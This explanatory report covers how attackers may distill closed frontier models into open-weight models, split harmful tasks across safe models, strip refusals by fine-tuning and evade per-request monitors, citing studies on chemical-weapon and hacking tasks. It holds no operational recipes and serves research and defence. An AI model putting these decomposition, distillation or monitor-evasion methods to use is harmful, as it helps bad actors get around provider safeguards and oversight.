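# Distilling closed frontier models into open-weight models to gain biological or cyber capability

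## How distillation works and why it matters for misuse

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper models. It also lets someone who can only send questions to a company's best model transfer some of that model's ability to a second model that the company does not control. This is a commercial concern in most fields, but in virology or network intrusion it is also a safety concern, because the teacher usually has safeguards that the student may lack.

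### Closed and open-weight models

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts. The provider of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Customers reach the model through a product or an API (application programming interface, which lets their software send and receive text), so the provider can log, filter and refuse requests and ban accounts. With an open-weight model, anybody can download the weights, run the model privately and train it further. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never withdraw them once they are public. The framework comes partly from Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open weights itself. It fully acknowledges the benefits of open weights, which let outsiders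 audit a model and let organisations with sensitive data run it on their own premises.

Open-weight models are usually weaker than the best closed ones, but not by much. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the best open models four to seven months behind on cyber skill in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of four months on general ability in May 2026, and six to seven months on cyber skill in October. These lags roughly limit what distillation can add to the best open models, since an attacker who waits half a year may get similar ability without distilling. That limit may not hold, however. AISI warned that its figure does not predict whether open models will reproduce the unusually large jumps it saw in two closed models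 in April 2026. Small models that run on ordinary hardware are also further behind, so they have more to gain from distillation.

Providers of closed models typically combine classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers, with refusal training, which changes the weights so that the model declines harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone running a downloaded open-weight model can switch off the external filters and undo the refusals with further training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites one team that reversed the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and another that found that even training on harmless data weakened refusals. *Jailbreak-Tuning* shows that fine-tuning services for closed models can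 also be used to undo refusals, but the provider can change or withdraw those services.

Researchers are still working on sturdier safeguards, and their results are disputed. Tse and colleagues rate removing hazardous text from the training data among the most durable defences, reasoning that nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes this, arguing that filtering may add little or no resistance once one accounts for how the model's weights are parameterised. Distillation is a problem for this defence either way, because a stronger teacher model could supply the missing knowledge.

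Mistakes also last longer in open-weight models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, the company restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues observe that OpenAI can't do the same for its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Not every user needs the skill to remove a model's safeguards, because one competent team can do it and publish the result for everyone else.

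### Willingness and capability

The threat is easiest to understand as a combination of two properties, willingness and capability. Willingness means only how readily a model answers a harmful request, and capability means how good the answer is. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether distillation could combine them, and the slides for Kaunismaa and colleagues' conference talk present the idea in roughly these terms. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards.

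| Model | Willingness | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | High | Weak |
| Guarded closed model | Only with a jailbreak | Strong |
| Open-weight model after distillation | High | Strong |

The last cell needs evidence, and "strong" overstates what the attacker gains. In the chemistry experiment behind the slides, the main student made up about two-fifths of its gap to the closed model after training on harmless-looking answers, and Kaunismaa and colleagues acknowledge that students made this way do not yet match frontier models. They also started from an open model that someone had already altered so that it never refuses, so training on the teacher's answers only had to add capability.

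Even a partial transfer of capability makes account bans less effective. An actor who jailbreaks a closed model, or who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking parts and sends it the hard ones, needs the model every time and risks losing the account with each use. An actor who distills the model needs it only while collecting training data. After that, the student model runs on the actor's own machines, and banning the account doesn't affect it.

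### Training on a teacher's text

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced the name "distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), crediting the basic strategy to earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. They wanted to compress a large network, or many networks averaged together, into one small enough to serve to many users, while keeping the accuracy. In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's outputs, its errors fell to 74.

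Hinton and colleagues trained the student model on the teacher's full set of probabilities, which carry more information than its top answer alone. A network that classifies a picture as a BMW also gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and those ratios reflect how it generalises. In one experiment, they removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when shown other digits.

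Most providers of closed models do not share the models' output probabilities, so outsiders usually have to distill from text. They collect prompts in the area of interest, send them to the closed model (the teacher) and store its replies. They then filter out refusals, broken replies and wrong answers. A program can often check code or arithmetic, but an expert or another model has to judge a laboratory procedure, and errors get through. The last step is supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on the prompts paired with the teacher's replies.

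Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produce them one at a time, giving a probability to every possible next token. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the teacher's reply. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is the negative log-probability that the student assigns to that reply:

Loss = −[ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ]

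Each p is the student's probability for the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the teacher's tokens so far. If the student assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 to the tokens of a three-token reply, the loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30, or about 3.2. Most of it comes from the third token, which has the lowest probability. Training adjusts the weights to raise these probabilities. If they rise to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4, the loss drops to about 1.4.

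The formula uses only the teacher's text, not its weights or probabilities, so an API customer can carry out the whole process. There is also reason to expect it to work reasonably well. Ideally, the student would match the teacher's whole distribution over replies, q, by minimising −Σ q(y | x) log p(y | x), a sum over every reply the teacher might give. Nobody can compute that sum, but it equals the average of −log p(y | x) over replies drawn from q, and a reply from the API is such a draw (or close to one, depending on the provider's settings). The average loss over many collected replies therefore estimates the ideal loss. Kim and Rush (2016) noted this equivalence in a footnote in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that without access to the teacher's probabilities, distillation reduces to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's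 text.

Kim and Rush also supplied early evidence that text alone is enough for some purposes. They trained small translation models on a single translation per sentence from a larger model, the most probable one their search could find. That translation accounted for only about 1 to 2 percent of the teacher's total probability, yet their best student came close to the teacher's quality and ran ten times faster. Translation is a narrow task, so we can't infer from this result how much biology or hacking ability would transfer. A student trained only on text loses the information about alternatives that let Hinton's network recognise a digit it had never been shown. Long replies make up for some of this, since a page of worked explanation holds far more information than a one-word label.

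The student in these cases is already a fully trained model with broad knowledge, so fine-tuning may teach it something new or may bring out what it could already nearly do. A higher score alone does not distinguish the two.

### Answers, reasoning and records of action

The loss function is the same whatever the teacher's text contains, but the contents considerably affect what the student learns and how easily an outsider can obtain the text.

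The simplest training material is the teacher's final answers, which every customer receives. They show the student what a good result looks like but may leave out how the teacher got there. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer, including false starts and checks, and training on traces gives the student a method to imitate. *Adversarial Distillation*, a February 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes traces as a prime target for this reason. It notes that companies typically obscure the full text and that outsiders try to extract it.

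An agent trajectory is the full record of an AI agent's attempt at a task, including its reasoning, the commands it issued and the results. Trajectories are most relevant to cyber skill, where success means trying something, reading an error message and trying something else over many steps. They are also harder for a provider to hide completely, because when an agent works on the customer's own computer, the customer can see the commands and results even if the provider conceals the reasoning.

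Imitation has a known weakness in long tasks. During supervised fine-tuning, the student always continues from the teacher's text, but in use it must continue from its own, so an early mistake can lead to situations the teacher's examples don't cover. In reinforcement learning, the student makes its own attempts, which are scored, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires a source of scores but not a teacher, although a teacher can serve as the judge. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies a combination of the two approaches, in which the student writes its own responses and receives feedback derived from the teacher's text. Scoring is easy when a computer can check the outcome, such as whether a program runs or crashes. In much of biology, the real check is a laboratory experiment, which makes reinforcement learning slower and more expensive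 there.

### How to express the amount transferred

A raw test score after distillation means little without knowing where the student began and what a strong model would score. The usual measure is performance gap recovered, or PGR, which Kaunismaa and colleagues define in this way:

PGR = (student after training − student before training) / (reference model − student before training)

Suppose an open-weight model scores 2 on a test of hazardous skill, a stronger reference model scores 4, and training on the stronger model's outputs lifts the open model to 3. The open model has closed one point of a two-point gap, so the PGR is (3 − 2) / (4 − 2), or 50 percent. If training lifted it to 5, it would have overtaken the reference model, and the PGR would be (5 − 2) / (4 − 2), or 150 percent. If training made it worse, the PGR would be negative. For the digit errors reported by Hinton and colleagues,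 where fewer is better, the PGR is (146 − 74) / (146 − 67), or about 91 percent.

PGR values above 100 percent are easy to misread, partly because the reference model may not be the teacher. Kaunismaa and colleagues report a PGR of about 180 percent on one task, but the training text came from Claude 4 Opus and the reference was the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the student beat the older model but not necessarily its teacher. PGR also inflates when the gap between the student's starting score and the reference score is small. If the student improves from 2.0 to 2.4 and the reference scores 2.2, PGR is 200 percent, even though the difference might be noise.

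A model with a high PGR can also pose little danger if the reference model was of no practical use to an attacker. Governments and developers mostly want to know a model's uplift, meaning how much better a person can do a harmful task with the model than without it. Uplift depends on the person's training, equipment and alternatives as well as on the model, whereas PGR only compares models with each other.

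### The company and the malicious group

Discussions of unauthorised distillation often treat two kinds of actor with different goals as one. The Frontier Model Forum brief, for instance, uses "malicious actors" too broadly, applying it throughout to people who distil covertly, whatever they want the student model for.

A company that copies a rival's model wants a product with general ability across mathematics, coding, conversation and tool use, and it needs to query the rival's model at scale to get it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes campaigns of more than 16 million exchanges to three Chinese laboratories. Such a company may have no interest in weapons, but the student model may still pick up hazardous skills along with the rest, without the teacher's safeguards, and the company may then publish the weights.

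A malicious group that wants only one skill can accept a student model that is poor at everything else. It may therefore need far less data than a company would, which would make it harder to notice among ordinary customers, but it also has less money and fewer engineers. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so they expect the risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. A small group would probably have to settle for a smaller student. Alternatively, it could wait for a company to do the expensive training and publish the model, then download it and add only the narrow training it still lacks.

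Evidence about one of these actors does not carry over neatly to the other. We can learn from millions of exchanges what it takes to build a competitive general model, but very little about how many a group would need to teach a model one dangerous task. Likewise, a laboratory result on a single hazardous skill does not show that a company's broad copying transfers that skill. Whether distillation is permitted is a separate question. A developer that distils its own model into a cheaper version breaks nobody's terms, and Anthropic calls the method "widely used and legitimate". But if the developer publishes the smaller model's weights, outsiders can strip its safeguards as they can with any other open-weight model.

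## Combining models that are each safe alone

In a decomposition attack, an attacker splits a harmful task, sends the hard but harmless-looking parts to a closed model, and gives the rest to an open-weight model that won't refuse. The attack requires no training, but Kaunismaa and colleagues describe it as the closest relative of their own distillation method. Both methods work because a closed model can contribute to harm without ever giving a harmful answer.

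### Splitting the work between two models

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, described the attack formally. The attacker has a set of models, M, and a test, r, where r(o) = 1 if the output o does the harmful job and 0 if it doesn't. At turn n, the attacker uses the transcript τ of all earlier prompts and outputs to choose the next prompt and the next model:

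a(M, τ, r) = (xₙ, mₙ)

The chosen model then produces an output, oₙ = mₙ(xₙ). The attacker wins as soon as r(oₙ) = 1 and loses after N failed turns. When M holds a single model, this is roughly the misuse test that developers run before release. Even if every model in M passes that test on its own, the attacker may still win by using two of them.

The definition only makes sense if the attacker is limited in some way, because a person who could already write the harmful output could have any model copy it. Jones and colleagues mostly studied automated attackers, where a human chooses one strategy in advance and applies it to every task.

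"Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models" tests two strategies. In manual decomposition, a person works out how to divide a type of task. To produce software with a deliberate security flaw, for instance, the closed model wrote sound code and the weak model then added the flaw. Automated decomposition is for tasks that people can't easily divide. The weak model generates harmless tasks that resemble the harmful one, the closed model solves them, and the weak model attempts the original task with those solutions in its prompt. The name is slightly misleading, since this strategy gives the weak model worked examples of similar tasks rather than dividing the original one.

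The closed models were three versions of Claude 3 for text and DALL-E 3 for images. The weak models were from the Llama 2 and Mistral families for text and Stable Diffusion v1.5 for images. The table shows success rates for some of the pairs. Jones and colleagues tested some models alone in two ways, with a single prompt and with the same model handling every part. In those cases, the table gives the higher success rate.

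| Task | Models | Weak model alone | Closed model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a planted flaw | Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus | 3% | 0% | 43% |
| Code with a planted flaw | Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 0% | 50% |
| Scripts for hacking | Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 11% | 2% | 22% |
| Nude images in unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion v1.5 and DALL-E 3 | 2% | 0% | 30% |

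Splitting a coding task without a stronger model helped the weak models little. Llama 2 70B rose from 2 to 3 percent, and Mistral 7B fell from 24 to 17 percent. The gains therefore came from the closed model.

Jones and colleagues emphasise the first row, which shows the largest gain in the coding experiment. Mistral 7B could already do about a quarter of those tasks alone, so pairing it with Opus only doubled its score, and the larger Mixtral's score rose from 25 to 31 percent. A fourth experiment, on tweets meant to turn people against a politician, also favoured the combination, but GPT-4 simulated the people.

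GPT-4 also judged whether the code worked, and Claude 3 Opus wrote the coding and hacking tasks. The experiments did not include a serious attempt to jailbreak the closed models, so they don't show whether splitting a task between models works better than jailbreaking one. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The argument that testing models one at a time misses the risk from combining them does not depend on the percentages.

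### Judging safety by all the answers together

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) argues that checking answers one at a time is the wrong test in principle. Someone using a jailbreak needs the model to produce a forbidden output, which the provider can detect and block by inspecting each output. What the paper calls an inferential adversary only wants information, which it may be able to infer from many permitted answers. Safety against this adversary depends on how much all the answers reveal together.

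They measure this with multiple-choice questions. Let p₀ be the probability that the attacker's model gives to the correct, dangerous answer before it questions the closed model, and p₁ the probability afterwards:

Leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀)

With natural logarithms, a rise in the correct answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 is a leakage of about 1.98. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold, but the leakage is only 0.02, because the attacker's model still assigns the correct answer a very low probability.

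Glukhov and colleagues took biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, a public test of weapons-related knowledge, and kept those that a safety filter flagged. In biology, a small Mistral model had an average gain of 0.95 when it asked a larger model harmless-looking sub-questions, compared with 0.43 when it used an automated jailbreak. The sub-question method set off the filter about once in three attacks, while the jailbreak averaged more than one flag per attack. In chemistry, the model's advantage from asking sub-questions was too small to be statistically clear.

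To guarantee protection against such an attacker, a provider would have to cap the total leakage. If the answers are independent and each leaks at most ε, then k answers leak at most kε. To cap the total at 1 over 100 questions, the provider must hold each answer to 0.01. Glukhov and colleagues propose returning the real answer only some of the time and an empty reply otherwise. If the most revealing answer would leak 0.5, the provider can return it 2 percent of the time (0.01 / 0.5). Honest users whose questions go through the same mechanism also get an answer only 2 percent of the time.

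Glukhov and colleagues prove that any guarantee of this kind limits how useful the model can be. No provider could run their scheme as it stands, because the provider would need to know what attackers already believe and which facts to forbid, but the scheme does show how much usefulness a real guarantee would sacrifice. They compare this to data privacy, where deleting names from a dataset failed to protect people because combinations of other details still identified them.

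### Why test questions must be both refused and hard

Experiments on splitting a harmful question between models can mislead unless the closed model refuses the question and the open model cannot answer it alone. Otherwise, an attacker could use just one model and would have no reason to split the question. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that existing tests failed one condition or the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9 percent of the WMDP questions without refusing, while weak models did well on HarmBench, a common set of harmful requests. They also note that the example hacking tasks from Jones and colleagues do not trigger refusals in strong models such as GPT-4o.

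Brown and colleagues therefore built a new benchmark. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to be more harmful and more difficult, then applied three filters. The first kept questions to which several strong models that were willing to respond all gave the same answer, as a sign that the question had an answer. The second kept those that Claude refused, and the third kept those that weak open models got wrong in at least four of five attempts. The first filter left 4,042 questions and the second left 1,227. The final set had only 50 questions on biology and 15 on cybersecurity.

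The researchers measure an attack's gain as its success rate minus that of the weak model alone. The attacker's weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, was close to random guessing on the biology questions. When it split the questions into parts and asked GPT-5 about each part, it got 45 percent right. Asking GPT-5 directly gave 1 percent, because it refused almost everything, and the best of four jailbreaks gave 19 percent. Splitting had less of an advantage with models that refused less. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 65 percent of the questions correctly when asked directly, and jailbreaks raised that to 89 percent, slightly more than splitting achieved.

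The weak model's starting score is low partly because Brown and colleagues discarded questions it could answer. The answer key is also based on agreement between models, which can make the same mistake, and there are only 50 questions.

The gain also shrinks as open models improve. Qwen3-235B, a much stronger open model, scored 73 percent both alone and with help from GPT-5, although help from Gemini raised its score to 85 percent. An attacker with one of the best open models may therefore gain little from splitting, and also has less to gain from distillation.

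The gain was smaller in cybersecurity than in biology. Brown and colleagues attribute this partly to closed models refusing far fewer of the cyber questions, so an attacker could often ask them directly. That explains why splitting added little to direct questioning, but it is a weaker explanation for the modest gain over the weak model, which is what they measured. With only 15 questions, each one is worth almost seven percentage points, so the difference between the two fields may not mean much.

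A later experiment with practical hacking exercises suggests that these questions understated the effect in cyber (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*). The open model gpt-oss-120b solved none of a difficult subset alone, but solved 37 to 40 percent when it directed GPT-5.2 agents that did not know the overall goal. Providers don't necessarily refuse to help with training exercises like these, so the result is better evidence about combined ability than about getting past refusals.

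### Detecting a split task

A provider that judges each request separately will miss many split tasks. The 2025 benchmark team tested Llama Guard, a standard safety filter, on sub-questions and measured an AUC of 0.60. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Storing each user's most suspicious requests and having a larger model judge them together reached 0.86. But when Brown and colleagues set this kind of detector to catch 90 percent of harmful cases, fewer than one in five of its flags were correct.

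Systems from 2026 do better, though mostly on easier material. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups requests by apparent purpose without knowing who sent them. It caught more than 76 percent of harmful tasks while flagging under 0.2 percent of harmless requests, but the tasks came from general safety benchmarks, which contain little difficult biology or hacking. The monitor from Brown and colleagues (2026), which links related activity across accounts, caught 66 percent of split hacking tasks, against 55 percent for an ordinary monitor. Its false-positive rate was 1.5 percent, which would produce many false alarms on a service with millions of users.

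Monitors can also give warnings at the wrong time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) found that monitors distinguished split harmful tasks from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.95, but the first warning often came before the agent's first harmful step or after the task was complete. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proved that requests alone do not reveal whether separate users will later pool their answers, so even a better classifier could not determine this from the requests.

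### When splitting fails

Decomposition depends on the hard parts of a harmful task looking harmless and the harmful parts being easy. If the hardest part is plainly harmful, the closed model should refuse it and the attacker is stuck. These experiments don't measure how often those conditions hold. One benchmark, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), contains 253 harmful tasks that divide into six parts on average, but it doesn't measure this either, because its tasks were designed to be divisible.

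Someone also has to decide how to split the task, and it isn't clear how much expertise that takes. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Divide-or-Conquer?*, found that a small model could learn to split reasoning problems more easily than to solve them, since solving requires knowledge of the subject. Brown and colleagues (2025) found something similar when they trained their weak model to split harmless questions better and let it ask more sub-questions. These changes raised its success rate with GPT-5 from 45 to 51 percent, but the training did not make it better at answering the biology questions on its own.

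But these were multiple-choice questions, and the weak model saw the answer options before splitting each question, so it could ask about each option in turn. A novice planning a real project has no such list and may not know that an important step exists. A good split also depends on the solver's abilities. In *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026), a system trained to copy reference splits matched them more closely than one trained to account for the solver's abilities, but produced fewer correct programs.

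Putting the answers back together can be just as difficult. In the planted-flaw experiment, Llama 2 13B succeeded 4 percent of the time and Llama 2 70B succeeded 43 percent of the time, though both had Claude 3 Opus as a partner. Adding a flaw to finished code was supposed to be the easy part. Splitting can also make results worse, as Brown and colleagues found when they divided questions that the closed model was willing to answer whole. Some work may not divide at all. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) compared nine models, ranging from very small to frontier, and they all scored the same on the tasks that divided cleanly. On the one task that didn't, the score still depended on the strength of the model.

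These problems are probably less serious in cyber, where an attacker who splits a task badly can run the result, see it fail and try again. In biology, checks are slower, and an attacker without training may not be able to tell which part was wrong. An expert could choose and combine the parts much better, but also needs the closed model less. The larger gain in biology on the 2025 benchmark is weak evidence about whole projects, because answering an exam question involves little dividing of tasks or combining of parts.

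### From using the answers once to training on them

In automated decomposition, the weak open model has the closed model's worked examples only in its prompt, so they are gone when the conversation ends. If the attacker saves many of these examples and trains the open model on them, its weights retain what it learns. Kaunismaa and colleagues point out that the attacker then needs only the open model.

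The attacker doesn't need a particular harmful task in mind while collecting answers to train on. In an elicitation attack, all of the questions can come from a harmless neighbouring field. Detectors that look for requests adding up to one harmful task may miss this, because the questions may not add up to anything harmful.

Training has two disadvantages for an attacker compared with splitting. First, it gives the provider more chances to notice, because it takes more requests. The splitting experiments used between one and about a dozen requests to the closed model for each task, while Kaunismaa and colleagues trained on thousands of answers. Second, the student must generalise. In a decomposition attack, the weak model is given the closed model's answers to the relevant sub-questions, but a trained student has to choose the steps and join them itself, on a task that its training examples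 may not cover.

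## Training an open model on harmless answers from a nearby field

The main evidence that training a model on harmless answers can give it a dangerous skill comes from chemistry. In a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Kaunismaa and colleagues trained open models on a closed model's answers to ordinary chemistry questions and tested them on chemical weapons tasks. Four of the six authors worked at Anthropic, which also made the main teacher models. One of them, Erik Jones, had led the earlier research on combining models that are each safe alone.

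They chose chemical weapons for two reasons. First, Anthropic researchers had already built a guarded system to block exactly these tasks, so there was a serious safeguard to test against. Second, a small error in chemistry, such as one wrong ingredient or temperature, can ruin a whole procedure, which makes chemistry closer to biology than to cyber in that respect.

### Design and controls

The researchers used eight test requests from Anthropic's earlier work, each asking for instructions on making or processing a weapon. The four student models were Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B (8B means 8 billion parameters). For each, the researchers downloaded a version that someone else had already altered so that it never refused.

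Starting from such models kept changes in willingness to answer from affecting the scores. Harmless training data can weaken refusals by itself, as it did for three ordinary open models in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026). Students that started out refusing might therefore have scored higher only because they refused less.

In the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote and answered about 5,000 questions on harmless chemistry from the same broad branch as the weapons. The researchers had a jailbroken copy of Claude rate each substance three times, from 1 to 5, for its usefulness to a weapons programme, and dropped any that averaged more than 2. A real attacker would have no reason to filter the substances, but the researchers wanted any gain to come from material that a provider has no obvious reason to refuse. The filter's reliability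 depended on Claude's judgement.

To check whether the closed model contributed to any rise in score after training, Kaunismaa and colleagues ran two controls on roughly similar amounts of text. In one, the open model trained on questions and answers it had written itself, which tests whether the training procedure helps without a stronger teacher. In the other, it trained on free chemistry textbooks, from high-school to undergraduate level, which tests whether public information works just as well.

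### Scoring answers that nobody can try out

The researchers did not test these instructions in a laboratory, so the result depends heavily on how they scored the text. They began with keyword rubrics from Anthropic's earlier work. For each rubric, a helpful-only version of Claude (one trained to answer without refusing) answers the task many times, and the technical terms that keep recurring become the keywords. An answer's score is the share of those keywords it contains, so an answer can score well even if its steps are in an impossible order.

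The researchers then developed a second method, which they call anchored comparison. A jailbroken Gemini 2.5 Pro compares the tested answer with several strong answers from other models, called anchors. It splits the task into three or four subgoals and marks both answers from 1 to 5 on each. The final score is:

Score = 4 + average of (mark for the tested answer − mark for the anchor)

An answer as good as the anchors scores 4. If the anchors average 4 and the tested answer averages 2.5, the score is 4 + (2.5 − 4), or 2.5. The anchors only supply a fixed point of comparison, so they don't have to be correct. But the judge has to know enough chemistry to tell which of two procedures is better.

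The researchers checked both methods in three ways. They used GPT-4.1 to insert realistic mistakes into good answers and tested whether the scores fell. They had chemical weapons experts compare 120 pairs of answers. They also used both methods to score expert-vetted, published procedures for harmless chemistry, alongside two models' attempts at the same tasks.

| Check | Keyword rubric | Anchored comparison |
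|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes that lowered the score | 10.5% | 50.9% |
| Agreement with experts on the better answer | 75% | 88% |
| Score of vetted procedures | 40% of keywords | 4.6 out of 8 |
| Score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same tasks | 82% of keywords | 2.6 out of 8 |
| Score of Llama 3.3 70B on the same tasks | 40% of keywords | 0.8 out of 8 |

The rubric, which counts keywords, agreed with the experts barely more often than a rule of always picking the longer answer, which agreed 72 percent of the time. It also rated the vetted procedures no higher than Llama's attempts and far below Claude's. Kaunismaa and colleagues caution that these were research-level procedures, harder for models than the weapons tasks, so this check probably exaggerates the problem. Even so, the rubric is a poor way to judge a student model trained on thousands of Claude's answers, because it is built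 from terms Claude uses often.

Anchored comparison is clearly better, but it still missed about half of the planted mistakes. It caught only 73 percent of even the crudest ones, such as a temperature two and a half times too high. Some of this error cancels out in PGR, because the same judge scores the student before training, the student after training and the reference model. But if training replaced obvious mistakes with subtle ones, the error would not cancel, and the student would look more improved than it was.

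The 88 percent figure also covers only the four of eight tasks that the experts saw, and the judge compared the two answers directly, without the anchors it used in the main experiment. The researchers revised the judge's instructions after hearing from the experts and then measured agreement on the same 120 pairs, though the earlier version had scored almost as well, at 87 percent. Surge AI, the company that supplied the experts, reported that they were impressed by the judge but found that it made occasional numerical errors and could be too lenient toward the answer it rated higher. An expert's preference for one answer also doesn't show that either would work.

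Answer length could also have distorted the results, because the judge tended to favor longer answers. On the worst-affected task, an extra 1,000 characters added about 11 percentage points of PGR. Claude's answers to that task were about 4,000 characters longer than Llama's, so a student that copied only Claude's length could have closed 44 percent of the gap, which is more than the study's main result. In every main experiment except the one on the amount of training data, the researchers therefore steered all the models towards answers of about the same length and discarded answers that missed the target by too much.

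### How much of the gap training closed

Training on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harmless answers gave Llama 3.3 70B an average PGR of 38.8 percent, measured by anchored comparison against a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This was the largest gain among the four students, and the smallest was 24.7 percent, for Llama 3.1 8B. Measured with the rubric, the gain for Llama 3.3 70B was 61.5 percent, but that figure is probably inflated for the reasons above.

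The averages include only tasks on which Claude beat the untrained student by at least four standard errors. This prevents a tiny gap from producing a huge PGR by chance. The figures therefore cover only tasks on which Claude had a clear lead, and attackers may care about other tasks too.

Neither control produced a gain close to the one from training on the frontier model's answers. Training on the open model's own answers produced small gains or losses across the four student models. Training Llama 3.3 70B on textbooks made it slightly worse, at −4.6 percent. The researchers then turned the textbook sections into questions and answers to check whether the format was the problem, and the result was −1.7 percent, indistinguishable from zero.

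The first control is good evidence that a stronger teacher matters. Kaunismaa and colleagues conclude from the second that public data is not enough for this kind of gain, but the control doesn't support a conclusion that broad. It shows that training on introductory textbooks didn't help. Those textbooks mostly explain principles, whereas the tests required detailed procedures. The experiment doesn't show whether professional literature would help.

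Training the student on the teacher's answers also worked better than putting them in its prompt. When the researchers put up to 50 answers in Llama's prompt, the best PGR was 17.5 percent, and adding more examples did not consistently improve it. This kind of prompting resembles automated decomposition. The comparison with training is imperfect because the two experiments used somewhat different data and the researchers did not filter answers by length in the prompting experiment.

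The harmless tasks with vetted answers give only a rough idea of what closing 39 percent of the gap would mean in practice. On those tasks, training raised Llama's score from 0.8 to 1.4, while Claude scored about 2.6 and the vetted procedures 4.6. Llama therefore closed about a third of its gap to Claude but only about a sixth of its gap to a procedure known to work. These tasks were harder than the weapons tasks, so a sixth may be too low for the weapons tasks. Still, the comparison shows that PGR can look impressive when the reference model is itself far from expert.

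#### Newer teachers and more data

Better teachers produced larger gains. The researchers repeated the experiment with the same student and successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI as teachers, and the score rose with each release. With Claude 4 Opus as the teacher, Llama 3.3 70B reached a PGR of 71.1 percent.

The reference was still the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so if Opus was better than Sonnet at these tasks, Llama closed a smaller share of its gap to Opus. Even so, the trend is bad for defenders, because an open model that was already public became more dangerous when a company released a better closed one, without the attacker doing anything new.

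Llama was still improving on three tasks at 10,000 training examples, but its gains on some others levelled off after 500. In their conference talk, Kaunismaa and colleagues said that about 1,000 examples were enough for a significant gain. By comparison, the commercial copying campaigns involved millions of exchanges. The test of different data sizes did not control for answer length, so some of the apparent improvement from more data may come from longer answers.

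#### Distance from the target field

The training material had to be close to the target. The researchers again used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher to generate harmless questions and answers in several fields, and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B on each field's material.

| Harmless training material | Average PGR on the weapons tasks |
|---|---|
| Same branch of chemistry, production procedures | 33.7% |
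| Same branch of chemistry, other laboratory work | 28.6% |
| Biology | 16.9% |
| Another branch of chemistry, general | 11.2% |
| Another branch of chemistry, production procedures | 7.4% |

Biology ranks above a neighbouring branch of chemistry because one of the eight "chemical" tasks was really about a biological agent, and training on biology helped a lot with that one. Several tasks also needed general skills, such as laboratory safety or checking a product's purity, which a student could pick up from many sciences. Training on distant fields therefore probably improved chemical skill even less than the table suggests.

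Kaunismaa and colleagues call this somewhat promising for defenders, because a provider might need to restrict only a narrow area. That area is small compared with all of science, but it includes much ordinary work by students, chemists and manufacturers.

### New knowledge, better use of old knowledge, or style

The gain has at least three possible explanations. The student may have learned facts it didn't know, become better at using facts it already had, or simply learned to write like Claude.

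Style alone can't explain most of the gain, because Claude's answers in the other fields had similar length and formatting, and training on them helped much less. The 7.4 percent gain from the least useful field is only a rough estimate of how much style might contribute, because training on an unrelated subject could also do some harm that hides part of the benefit.

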